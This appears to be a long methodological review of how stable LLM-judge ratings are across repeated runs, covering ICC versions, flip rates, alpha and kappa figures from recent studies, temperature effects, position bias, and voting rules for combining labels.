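A bare "ICC = 0.8" is ambiguous. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, applied six versions to one small dataset of four judges and six targets and got values from 0.17 to 0.91. Each version has a name with two numbers in it. The first number stands for the design of the study:

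- ICC(1,·) is for ratings with no link across items, for example because different judges rated different items.
- ICC(2,·) is for a set of judges who all rated every item and who stand for a larger population of judges. It measures absolute agreement, so a judge who always scores a point higher than the others lowers it.
- ICC(3,·) is for judges who all rated every item and are the only ones of interest. It measures consistency, which ignores constant differences between judges.

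The second number is 1 for the reliability of a single rating and *k* for that of the mean of *k* ratings. In the example, the four judges had very different averages, so the single-rating versions gave 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71. Many papers use a later notation, in which ICC(A,1) has the same formula as ICC(2,1), and ICC(C,1) has the same formula as ICC(3,1).

When one judge model rates the items repeatedly, the runs take the place of the judges. Fresh calls are interchangeable, so the one-way version, ICC(1,1), fits well as long as nothing changed between the runs. Liljequist and colleagues suggest checking this by computing all three single-rating versions. If they are nearly equal, there is no systematic shift and the one-way ICC is valid. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, there is a shift and the one-way ICC is misleading. The three values for the six texts are 0.557,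 0.552 and 0.523, with consistency the lowest, so there is no sign of a shift.

If scores had shifted systematically between trials, absolute agreement would be the right choice. A judge model that scores everything half a point higher on Tuesday than on Monday is not stable, but a consistency ICC would miss this. Koo and Li recommend absolute agreement for all studies of one rater's repeated ratings. They also recommend treating that rater as fixed, whereas Yagubyan used ICC(2,1), which treats the trials as a random sample. This changes the interpretation of the result but not its value, because both models use the same formula for absolute agreement.

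Most ICCs in papers about judge models compare different raters and not repeated runs, and there the best version depends on the purpose:

- *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses ICC(2,1) among the human graders but ICC(3,1) between each model and the human consensus. The reasoning is that if a model grades every student 0.3 points too low, adding 0.3 fixes it, while nothing so simple can repair a wrong order.
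- *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses ICC(A,1) and ICC(A,*k*), because it asks whether people and models give the same numbers.
- *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports both ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1). The first shows whether models and people agree on which responses are better, and the second whether they also use the scale in the same way.
- *Metric Match* (2026) uses ICC(3,*k*), which describes the average rating of a fixed panel. It says little about any one member.

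As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li rate an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. They note that there is no standard threshold for acceptable reliability and that readers should apply these labels to the confidence interval, not the estimate. They also recommend using at least 30 varied items. The ICC above comes from six texts, so it only illustrates the calculation.

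### What changes with the number of runs

Alpha, kappa and the single-run ICC measure how well one run predicts another. Adding runs makes these estimates more precise but doesn't systematically raise them. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs, found no significant effect on alpha, and went back to using three.

The ICC of the mean rises with the number of runs because averaging cancels part of the noise. The same 30 scores can therefore have an ICC of 0.557 for a single run and 0.863 for the mean. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* reports both figures for Claude Fable 5, which scored 18 simulated counselling sessions three times. On one scale, the ICC was 0.46 for a single run and 0.72 for the mean of three. Averaging has the same effect on human ratings. On another scale, 15 experts had an ICC of 0.20 individually and 0.79 as a panel,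 so the same ratings can be called poor or good depending on which figure the reader sees. The single-run figure is the relevant one for someone who plans to label each item once.

McDonald's omega, which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use for repeated judgments, measures the reliability of the combined runs, as the ICC of the mean does. It estimates how much of the variation in the sum of all runs comes from one shared underlying judgment, assuming that the runs' errors are independent of each other and of that judgment. If all runs are equally noisy, omega equals the ICC of their mean. With the 100 runs per question that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used, even a single-run reliability of 0.2 would give an omega of 0.96, so a high omega is not evidence that a single judgment can be trusted.

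The flip rate depends on the number of runs because it compares each run with the most frequent label in the same small sample, and that label leads partly by chance. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an item either of two labels. The true flip rate is 0.5, but ten runs usually won't split 5–5. If they split 6–4 or 3–7, whichever label is ahead counts as the majority, and the measured flip rate is 0.4 or 0.3.

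| Runs | Average flip rate of an evenly split item | Chance that all runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.44 | practically 0 |

Even with 50 runs, the average flip rate for an evenly split item is well short of 0.5. The bias is small for stable items, so it mainly makes the least stable items look more stable than they are. An item with a 90–10 split, for example, averages 0.098 on five runs, where the true value is 0.1. A study with three runs per item will tend to report lower flip rates than a study with 50, even with the same judge model and data. Entropy is also biased low, with an evenly split item averaging 0.83 bits on five runs when the true value is 1 bit.

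Pairwise agreement averages 0.5 for the evenly split item however many runs there are, so it is better for comparing studies that use different numbers of runs.

### One set of replays, three results

Zhu and Zhang scored their first 100 next-day replays in three ways:

| What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The whole ranking of ten solutions | 0.78 |
| The top choice | 0.95 |
| The order of each pair of solutions | 0.986 |

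Each ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, so the 100 rankings contain 4,500 pairs. Only 64 of these pairs changed order, but the changes affected 22 rankings. If the changes had been independent of one another, only a little over half of the rankings would have stayed the same.

Zhu and Zhang chose in advance to measure stability over the whole ranking. They point out that if they had chosen after seeing the data, either of the other two measures would have let them call the judge model nearly stable. They advise fixing the measure beforehand and matching it to how the rankings will be used. The 0.95 is relevant for keeping only the best of ten solutions, the 0.986 for turning the rankings into pairwise preferences for training, and the 0.78 only if the full order matters.

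For judge models that return probabilities, stability can likewise be measured on the verdicts or on the probabilities, depending on which the user needs. In the five passes by Rao and Callison-Burch, about 97% of the verdicts never changed, but even with the steadiest prompt format, only 35.8% of the probabilities were exactly the same each time.

### What a dataset average hides

In the six-text example, runs 3 and 5 have the same average score, 3.33, even though three of the six texts got different scores in the two runs. Text F went from 1 to 5, and the changes in the other two texts offset that increase.

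In real data, individual labels often change between runs while the average score stays nearly the same. *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, reports the stability of its judge model as the width of a confidence interval around the mean score. After ten repeats on 200 instances per task, the widths were between 0.009 and 0.021. A reader needs this width to compare the average scores of two chatbots, but it doesn't show how many of the 200 instances changed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed when the evaluation was run again, while the overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two chatbots being compared were almost equally good, which makes changes more likely, so the 21.2% shouldn't be taken as typical.

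The average of an item-level measure can also be misleading. Yagubyan's two judge models had mean flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% but medians of 4% and 6%, because a minority of very unstable questions raised the means.

Ayyagari's solution is to report both the share of items whose labels ever change and how often two runs disagree on those items. For the six texts, these are 4 out of 6 and 0.5, and their product is the overall disagreement of 0.333. Reporting both numbers matters because very different datasets can have the same overall disagreement. A figure of 5% could come from a tenth of the items getting either of two labels with equal probability, or from half of the items each getting a different label from usual about once in 20 runs. In the first dataset, a researcher can find the unstable items with a handful of runs and have a person check them. The second has no such group, and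 almost any item might be the next to change.

Item-level results matter most to people who act on individual labels. A developer who updates a chatbot and sees that it now fails 12 prompts it used to pass may start looking for the cause. *Behind Aggregate Scores* points out that the developer can't distinguish new failures from run-to-run variation unless someone has also rerun the evaluation without the update.

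## How unstable are model-generated ratings in practice?

Measured stability ranges from almost perfect to poor. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) found that four judge models repeated their yes-or-no answers more than 99% of the time on average. Haldar and Hockenmaier had a model compare pairs of chatbot conversations in three runs, and it gave the same verdict every time for only 61% of the pairs. The task, the settings and how close the items are to a boundary seem to explain most of this gap, while the age of the judge model explains very little.

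### Choosing the better of two answers

The 61% belongs to the most stable of three open-weight models, each of which Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three times at temperature 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was:

| Judge model | SummaC (is the summary consistent?) | MT-Bench (which chatbot is better?) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
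| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

A common rule of thumb asks for an alpha of at least 0.8, and none of the six values reaches it.

Norman and colleagues got far higher figures on MT-Bench. Their project collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models and ran 17 of them three to five times on the same items. Alpha ranged from 0.888 to 0.992, with a mean of 0.944. Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to the Llama model in the table, had an alpha of 0.954.

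The two studies used different settings. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0 and switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it. Haldar and Hockenmaier sampled at temperature 0.6, let their models reason, and asked in the prompt for an explanation before the verdict. Other differences in the prompts may also have contributed. The gap between two similar Llama models under different settings is several times larger than the gap between the best and worst of 17 models under the same settings.

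However, temperature 0 does not guarantee figures this high. *Behind Aggregate Scores* used GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 with a fixed model version, and 21.2% of outcomes still changed on a rerun, with a weighted kappa of 0.763 between runs. For the same model and temperature, Norman and colleagues measured alphas of 0.955 on MT-Bench and 0.891 on JudgeBench.

Part of the difference comes from how Arena-Hard, the benchmark in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, turns verdicts into outcomes. The judge model writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares two chatbots' answers on a five-step scale. It does this once in each order, and the average of the two verdicts decides the winner. If one verdict moves from a tie to a slight preference, a tied prompt can become a win. But counting such narrow wins as ties lowers the share of changed outcomes only to 19.3%, so most of the instability has another source.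 The most likely causes are the long written reasoning and the similar quality of the two chatbots.

The changes mostly cancelled out in the average score. Between the first two runs, ratings shifted towards one chatbot on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49. The remaining difference was still enough to change the tested chatbot's rank on a crowded leaderboard, where three runs with the same setup placed it 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

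Yagubyan also chose closely matched answers. The two small OpenAI models in that study had a mean flip rate of 13.6%, though a typical pair flipped much less often.

### Assigning categories and checking rules

Judge models tend to be more stable when the prompt defines the labels and the evidence is in the text. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) had six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, classify 428 problem reports from software projects. Each report described a bug in the project's own code, a bug caused by something outside it, or no bug. Each model ran three times with each of three prompts, at temperature 0.2.

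All three runs agreed on 81.5% to 97.2% of the reports, depending on the model and prompt, with a mean of 89.5%. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.804 to 0.963. Even the lowest value was above the best that Haldar and Hockenmaier found on SummaC, although the lower temperature probably helped.

Stability can be fairly high at higher temperatures too. *ListQA* (2026) tests whether chatbots can answer questions that call for a list of facts. Its judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, run at temperature 0.7. The score for each answer reflects how many of the expected facts it includes and how many of the facts it states are correct. When the judge rescored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times, 86.3% to 89.9% of the answers got the same score every time. Each chatbot's average score varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

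Shergadwala's agreement figures are the highest and need the most care to interpret. The study used 320 texts of the kind a personnel department might produce, such as performance reviews. Four judge models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, answered yes-or-no questions about whether each text followed its instructions, 90 times per text at temperature 0. Average agreement was at least 99.3% for every group of questions and reached 99.99% for questions of taste, such as whether the tone was motivational.

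Labels here were slightly less stable on questions with a checkable answer than on questions of taste. This is probably because the judges almost always answered yes to the questions of taste, and a judge that always answers yes never changes its label. Shergadwala also raises this possibility. On one checkable question, one of the answers was so rare that Fleiss' kappa was only 0.523, even though agreement was 99.8%.

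The explanations that came with the verdicts were far less stable. When the question was whether a text had at most 200 words, the judges' most common word count appeared in only 19% of the runs on average. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, but the verdict stayed the same because both counts are under 200. On a text closer to the limit, the same miscounting would have changed the label. High agreement on easy cases is therefore weak evidence of how a judge model will behave on cases near the limit. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code.

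### Scores on a scale

The stability of numeric scores depends heavily on the criterion. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) took real questions and answers from a company's chatbot and had five models score each answer ten times, from 0 to 1, for relevance, accuracy and completeness. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Completeness scores were the least stable overall.

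One answer, in which the chatbot explained that it could not provide a diagram the user wanted, suggests why ratings can vary. The Gemini models scored it as fully complete because it explained the limitation, while a GPT model gave it 0.5 because it offered no alternative. Although this disagreement was between models, both readings are defensible, and a single model could presumably switch between them from run to run.

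Stability also depended on the criterion when Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models rate summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen gave quite stable ratings for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had low alphas for fluency. If most of the summaries were fluent, though, alpha could be low even if the scores rarely changed.

A judge model's ratings can vary in more ways across runs when the scale is finer. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models each score 996 students' science answers three times. The models gave each answer 0 to 4 points on each of five aspects, such as whether it covered the right concepts, and the final score was the average of the five.

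| Model | ICC of a single run | Share of final scores that matched exactly | Mean difference between runs (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.935 | 36% | 0.24 |
| Qianwen (Qwen) | 0.945 | 41% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek | 0.977 | 72% | 0.10 |

The ICCs are excellent by the usual standard, yet two runs of GPT gave the same final score to barely a third of the answers. Both results are correct. The answers ranged from irrelevant to fully right, so a typical change of a quarter of a point hardly affected their order. And a final score made of five parts changes if any one part does. If the five aspects varied independently, each would only need to match 82% of the time for all five to match 36% of the time. (Zhao and Li don't give the exact versions of the models, which limits how far anyone can apply the figures.)

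However, a wide scale doesn't always produce many different scores. The two small models in Tiwari's study scored answers from 0 to 100, and more than 90% of the answers got the same score in all three runs. The rubric described five bands of about 20 points each, and a model that gives every answer in a band the same score is in effect using a five-point scale.

Essay scores fall somewhere in between. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 Brazilian and American school essays at least three times each at temperature 0.7. Sunkavalli measured dependability, which is read like an ICC and can refer to one run or to the mean of several. One or two runs were enough to reach 0.80, which by the standard formula implies at least 0.67 for a single run. Repeated runs of one model differed much less than the models did from each other. On the Brazilian essays, scored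 from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points.

It is harder to tell whether comparing is steadier than scoring, because few studies try both on the same material. In Yagubyan's study, which did, the models chose between the two answers in each pair 50 times and also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The single-run ICC for the scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The typical noise in a score was 0.6 points, which was larger than the average gap between the two answers in a pair (0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other).

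Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can make a negligible difference look decisive. But the same numbers are also consistent with direct comparison being more reliable than separate scoring. If someone ranked two answers by scoring each once, with noise of 0.6 points per score and a true gap of 0.19 to 0.36 points, the worse answer would come out ahead roughly 34% to 41% of the time, assuming normally distributed noise. The direct comparisons went against the majority verdict only about 14% of the time. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scores had little room to show a difference that a side-by-side reading might still reveal.

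Haldar and Hockenmaier found the opposite pattern, with all three of their models less stable when comparing chatbots than when labelling summaries. But the material differed as well as the format, and neither study supports a general rule.

### Temperature 0 and written reasoning

Lowering the temperature to 0 usually makes labels more stable, but the improvement varies widely. In Yagubyan's study, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The temperature-0 figures come from only ten trials per pair, and a pair whose verdict changes 5% of the time would show no change in 60% of such samples. The mean flip rates are therefore more reliable than the rate for any one pair.

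Yagubyan's shuffling of the answers also complicates the results, because a judge that always prefers the first answer will change its verdict whenever the order changes, at any temperature. GPT-4o-mini has some of this tendency. When Norman and colleagues reversed the order, it changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs.

Yagubyan probably shuffled the answer order at temperature 0 as well. If so, verdicts that depended entirely on order should have kept changing at that setting. So few of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts did that most of its original flips were probably due to sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini, more than half of the instability remained. Yagubyan attributes this remaining instability to the provider's servers, but order could explain some of it. One pair split evenly over its ten trials, and a fixed preference for the first answer would also produce an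 even split on average when the order is shuffled.

Lau also found that setting the temperature to 0 affected models unevenly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical scores in all ten runs, and the two GPT models became clearly more stable. The two Claude models hardly improved, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at 0 than at 1. Sunkavalli's test at temperature 0 suggested that sampling had caused most of the run-to-run variation in the essay scores.

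How much instability remains at temperature 0 depends on the judge model. Ayyagari tested four Gemini and Claude models on three benchmarks through the same cloud service. Verdicts varied at a rate of 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku models are not always this stable, however. Haiku 4.5 was slightly less stable than average in the MT-Bench tests by Norman and colleagues, and in Lau's tests it was one of the two models that temperature 0 barely helped.

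Asking for only a label may stabilize ratings as much as lowering the temperature does. *Behind Aggregate Scores* compared eight versions of a judge's instructions, all with GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. On a rerun, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed when the judge reasoned before its verdict, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a label. One would expect this difference if near-ties in the written reasoning cause many of the changes.

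The judge became more stable, but its verdicts also changed. When it returned only a label under the original criteria, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and a judge that declares more ties has fewer chances to switch from one winner to the other. The label-only instructions also omitted the request to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

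Haldar and Hockenmaier did not find that written reasoning made labels less stable on SummaC. Telling the models to think step by step left alpha almost unchanged, moving it from 0.788 to 0.780 for Qwen and from 0.326 to 0.322 for Llama. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt made no difference either. The step-by-step result is unsurprising for Qwen and DeepSeek, which are built to reason anyway. Llama is not, so its result is evidence against the idea that written reasoning always makes labels less stable. At temperature 0.6, though, sampling the label itself may have caused enough variation to obscure any effect of the reasoning.

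### Are newer models steadier?

The broader tests by Norman and colleagues, on 17 models, do not support Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion, based on three models, that newer and larger ones are more consistent. The table shows alpha between runs for ten of the 17.

| Judge model | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
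| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.960 | 0.941 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.955 | 0.891 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 0.934 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.889 | 0.868 |

Of the 17 models, the eight released in 2026 had a mean alpha of 0.930 on MT-Bench, and the nine older ones had 0.956. On JudgeBench, both groups averaged 0.913. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less stable than Claude Sonnet 4 on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.4-mini was less stable than GPT-4o-mini on both.

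Most models were less stable on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the first two were also the most accurate judges on JudgeBench. A model that can work out the correct answer should give more consistent ratings, so the strongest new models may have become more stable on hard items with a definite answer.

But a model can also be stable on hard items because it chooses answers by their position instead of their quality. Qwen 3 8B was the steadiest model on JudgeBench, yet it changed its verdict on 36.7% of the pairs when the order of the answers was reversed, so much of its consistency came from this bias.

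A judge's size predicts its stability no better than its age does. The smallest judge in Shergadwala's study, with 8 billion parameters, dropped to 88.6% agreement on a question that combined several conditions, while the largest stayed near 100%. Qwen 3 8B is the same size as that smallest judge.

The figures in the table describe the 2026 models with most of their reasoning turned off and the temperature at 0. Many people now use judge models that always reason and don't accept a temperature setting, and there is less evidence about how stable those are. The seven models that labelled tweets for Reiter and colleagues, including GPT-5.4, were very stable at temperature 1. Claude Fable 5 was much less stable on one scale for rating counselling sessions, and the recent models that labelled Sumerian myths were also much less stable. The tasks are too different to show a trend, but the results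 give no reason to assume that a new model will be stable.

### A minority of unstable items

Most label changes come from only some of the items. In Yagubyan's study, 15 of the 29 pairs produced about 90% of the verdicts that went against the majority. Those 15 had an average flip rate of 23.6%, compared with 2.9% for the other 14. Yagubyan sorted the pairs by flip rate, so some gap was inevitable, but not one this large. The unstable pairs also needed many more trials before their majority verdict settled.

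*Behind Aggregate Scores* avoids this circularity. It measured each prompt's margin, which is how far the average verdict was from a tie, in one run and counted the changes in outcome between other runs. With the instructions unchanged, 43.4% of the prompts with a margin of zero changed outcome, as did 33.8% of those half a point away. At the two largest margins, only about 5% did. Ayyagari similarly found that verdicts on close calls varied at a rate of about 40%. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in their tests of the decision model Jev.

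Items whose labels change between runs are often hard to classify correctly, as well as being close calls. In the problem reports that Gupta and colleagues used, all three runs agreed on 94.1% of the bugs in a project's own code, 91.9% of the reports that were not bugs, and 80.1% of the bugs with an outside cause. The models misclassified half of the bugs with an outside cause, compared with 12% of the bugs in a project's own code and 17% of the reports that were not bugs. Many of the reports contain evidence for more than one label, and a model that weighs this evidence differently from run to run will change its answer.

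Occasionally an unstable item gets scores from opposite ends of the scale. In Lau's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 1 gave most answers an accuracy score of 1 in every run, but for a few questions it gave 1 in some runs and 0 in others. Some odd scores come from extraction errors rather than the model's rating of the item. Lau also found replies that departed from the required format, which caused the program that extracted the scores to record wrong or invalid ones.

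A list of items that one judge model rates inconsistently may not apply to another model. On Yagubyan's coding questions, the mean flip rate was 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. On reasoning questions it was 11% and 32%, and on ethics questions 0% and 27%. Each of these categories had only two or three questions, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern of instability clearly differed between the two models. Both gave stable ratings on knowledge and role-play questions, with flip rates under 5%.

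Fine-grained scores are an exception to the pattern. In Zhao and Li's study, where GPT scored students' answers, about 64% of the final scores differed between two runs, usually by a small amount. Setting aside a few difficult answers would not fix this, because the noise affects most of the dataset.

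## How are category labels from several runs combined?

When the labels are categories, researchers can treat each run as a vote on an item's reference label. The voting rules differ in how many votes a label needs and in what happens when no label gets enough. (For numeric scores, a median or a mean is also possible.)

### Majority, plurality and supermajority

A strict-majority rule gives an item the label chosen in more than half of the runs, or no label if none was chosen that often. A plurality rule takes the most frequent label, however few votes it has. A supermajority rule requires a larger share than a strict majority, such as four runs out of five, and leaves an item unlabeled if no label reaches it. The researcher can drop those unlabeled items, mark them as ambiguous or have a person label them.

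| Votes in five runs | Strict majority | Plurality | At least four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | Leading label | Leading label | Leading label |
| 3–2 or 3–1–1 | Leading label | Leading label | No label |
| 2–1–1–1 | No label | Leading label | No label |
| 2–2–1 | No label | Tie | No label |

Of the six fictional texts, D and F each got three votes for "harmful" and two against. A majority vote labels both harmful, while a rule requiring four of five votes leaves both without a label.

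With two labels and an odd number of runs, strict majority (the label given by more than half of the runs) and plurality (the most frequent label) always give the same result. Many papers call both "majority voting". *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reverses the terms, using "majority" for the most frequent label and "plurality" for more than half.

The difference matters when there are three or more labels. Suppose a judge model labels a post "hate speech" with probability 0.40, "offensive" with probability 0.35 and "neither" with probability 0.25. In three runs, the chance that "hate speech" gets at least two votes is

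3 × 0.40² × 0.60 + 0.40³ = 0.352

The chance that each label gets one vote is 6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.21. A random choice among the three then picks "hate speech" a third of the time, which adds 0.07. The plurality label is therefore "hate speech" 42.2% of the time, against 40% for a single run. Tripling the number of runs raises the share by only 2.2 percentage points, and a second set of three runs would produce the same reference label only 35% of the time. A strict-majority rule would leave this post without a label in 21% of cases.

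### Ties and even numbers of runs

With two labels and ties settled by a coin toss, a majority vote over 2*n* runs gives each label the same chance of winning as a vote over 2*n* − 1, so an even number of runs does no better than the odd number just below it. If one of the 2*n* runs is discarded at random, a label that was ahead still wins, because its lead was at least two votes. If the labels were tied, the discarded run is equally likely to have come from either side, so each label wins half the time, as with a coin toss.

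Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves the same result algebraically for independent runs that share one probability per item. A label with probability 0.7 wins 70% of the time with one or two runs, and 78.4% of the time with three or four. Liu also warns that counting ties as wrong changes the result. If the 0.7 label is correct, a four-run vote scored that way is right only 65.2% of the time, which makes voting look worse than a single run.

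The proof fails for three labels, because discarding one of four runs can turn a 2–1–1 win into a three-way tie. For the post above, adding a fourth run raises the chance that the combined label is "hate speech" from 42.2% to 43.6%, and a fifth raises it to 44.3%.

Researchers break ties in several ways, some of which favour particular labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with eleven models, uses the tied label that comes first alphabetically. This is reproducible, but every tie between "harmful" and "not harmful" would go to "harmful". With four runs and a model equally likely to give either label, the item would be labelled "harmful" 69% of the time. A random choice treats the labels equally, but reproducing it requires the random seed. Liu notes that with two labels, taking the first run's answer is also fair,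 and it needs no seed.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, had eight models choose between two versions of an answer or declare a tie. When the models' vote was tied, the combined label was "Tie". This rule gives the same label to a pair that all eight models label a tie and to a pair on which they split four to four between the versions.

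In their study of software problem reports, Gupta and colleagues required at least two of the three runs to agree on a label. They also asked the models to give a probability for each of the three classes. When all three runs disagreed, they took the reference label from the run with the highest probability for its chosen class. If those probabilities were tied, they used alphabetical order.

The choice of tie-break hardly mattered in that study. At least two runs agreed on between 98.8% and 100% of the 428 reports for every pairing of model and prompt, so no more than about five reports per pairing needed a tie-break. Gupta and colleagues also reported the average and spread of the single-run results, so readers can see how much any one run could have changed the conclusions.

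### Requiring more than a majority

A higher threshold leaves out the items on which the runs disagree most. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this on three datasets with human scores. Its votes came from paraphrased versions of a prompt, not from repeated runs of one prompt, but the counting works the same way. The table shows the correlation with human scores:

| Dataset | Most frequent label | Average | More than half, others dropped | More than half, others averaged |
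|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Dropping the items without a majority gave the best figure every time, but this compares a smaller set of easier items with the full set. In the last column, which includes every item, the advantage over simple averaging remains on only one dataset. The threshold seems to work mainly by removing hard items, which is useful if the researcher can do without them.

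Leaving items out can also distort a study's conclusions about the whole dataset. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a supermajority rule to recompute the answers in a medical benchmark. The rule produced labels for 887 of 1,047 test items and deferred the other 160 as hard cases. At least 27.3% of the original labels appeared to be wrong. According to the study, the true figure could be considerably higher because errors are most likely among the deferred items.

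### Items with several labels

When a task allows more than one label per item, the usual method is to hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did this with human annotators, keeping each label that at least three of five assigned.

Taking a majority vote on each label separately can produce a combination that no run returned. If three runs return {anger, fear}, {fear, sadness} and {anger, sadness}, each label has two votes, so the result is all three labels. If the runs return {anger}, {fear} and {sadness}, no label has a majority, so the result is empty. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance whether an empty result means that none of the labels apply or that the runs returned different labels.

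In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o look for ten cognitive distortions in 2,530 texts by people describing their problems. Cognitive distortions are habitual errors of thinking, such as taking the blame for things outside one's control. Each model labelled each text five times per prompt, at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and a label counted only if it appeared in at least four of the five runs.

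If fewer than four runs agreed on a label, the text got one of two special labels. "Not sure if distortion" meant that at least one run had found no distortion. "Not sure which distortion" meant that every run had found a distortion but they disagreed about which. The share of texts given one of these two labels ranged from 3% with GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 to 16% with GPT-4o at temperature 0.7.

One text came from a mother whose five-year-old daughter said she heard voices. All five GPT-4 runs at temperature 0.5 found "personalization", three also found "fortune telling" and two found "emotional reasoning". A majority vote would have returned the first two labels, but the four-of-five rule returned only "personalization". GPT-4o, with the same prompt and temperature, found no distortion in three runs and "personalization" in two. A majority vote would have returned "no distortion", but the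 four-of-five rule returned "not sure if distortion".

It is less clear that the stricter rule produced better labels. A small classifier trained on GPT labels predicted unseen GPT labels better than one trained on human labels predicted unseen human labels, but a classifier can also learn consistent mistakes. When three psychology experts reviewed 101 texts on which the GPT and human labels differed, they favored the GPT labels about as often as the human labels, and they agreed poorly with one another (kappa = 0.20).

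### Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote adds up the confidence for each label instead of counting runs. The confidence can be a number the model gives in its response or the probability of the label token. If three runs return "not harmful" with confidence 0.5 each and two return "harmful" with confidence 0.9 each, "harmful" wins by 1.8 to 1.5. Ties are rare because the weights are seldom equal.

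*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defines the winning label as

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 𝟙[*a*ᵢ = *a*] · *c*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the answer from run *i*, *c*ᵢ is its rescaled confidence, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the run gave answer *a* and 0 otherwise. A setting in the rescaling step controls how much confidence counts. At one extreme all the weights are equal, and the rule becomes a plain vote.

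Weighting the votes could reduce the number of runs needed. If a model is right 60% of the time, an unweighted vote needs about 40 runs to reach 90% accuracy. If correct answers counted twice as much as wrong ones, the vote would need fewer than ten.

Weighting each run's vote by the model's confidence helps only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong about the same item. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this by having the small model Qwen2.5-7B answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Confidence was measured as the gap between the probability of the answer letter and that of the runner-up. Across all questions, correct answers had a large gap slightly more often than wrong ones (a difference of 5.9 percentage points), but there was no measurable difference between correct and wrong answers to the same question.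 A weighted vote compares only runs on the same question, so these confidences would not have helped it.

Even when a run's answer differed from the most frequent one, the model typically gave its chosen answer hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely answer. One would expect this if the written reasoning determines the answer before the model writes the letter. The test covered one small model and science questions, not ratings, but any judge model that reasons before giving a label could have the same problem.

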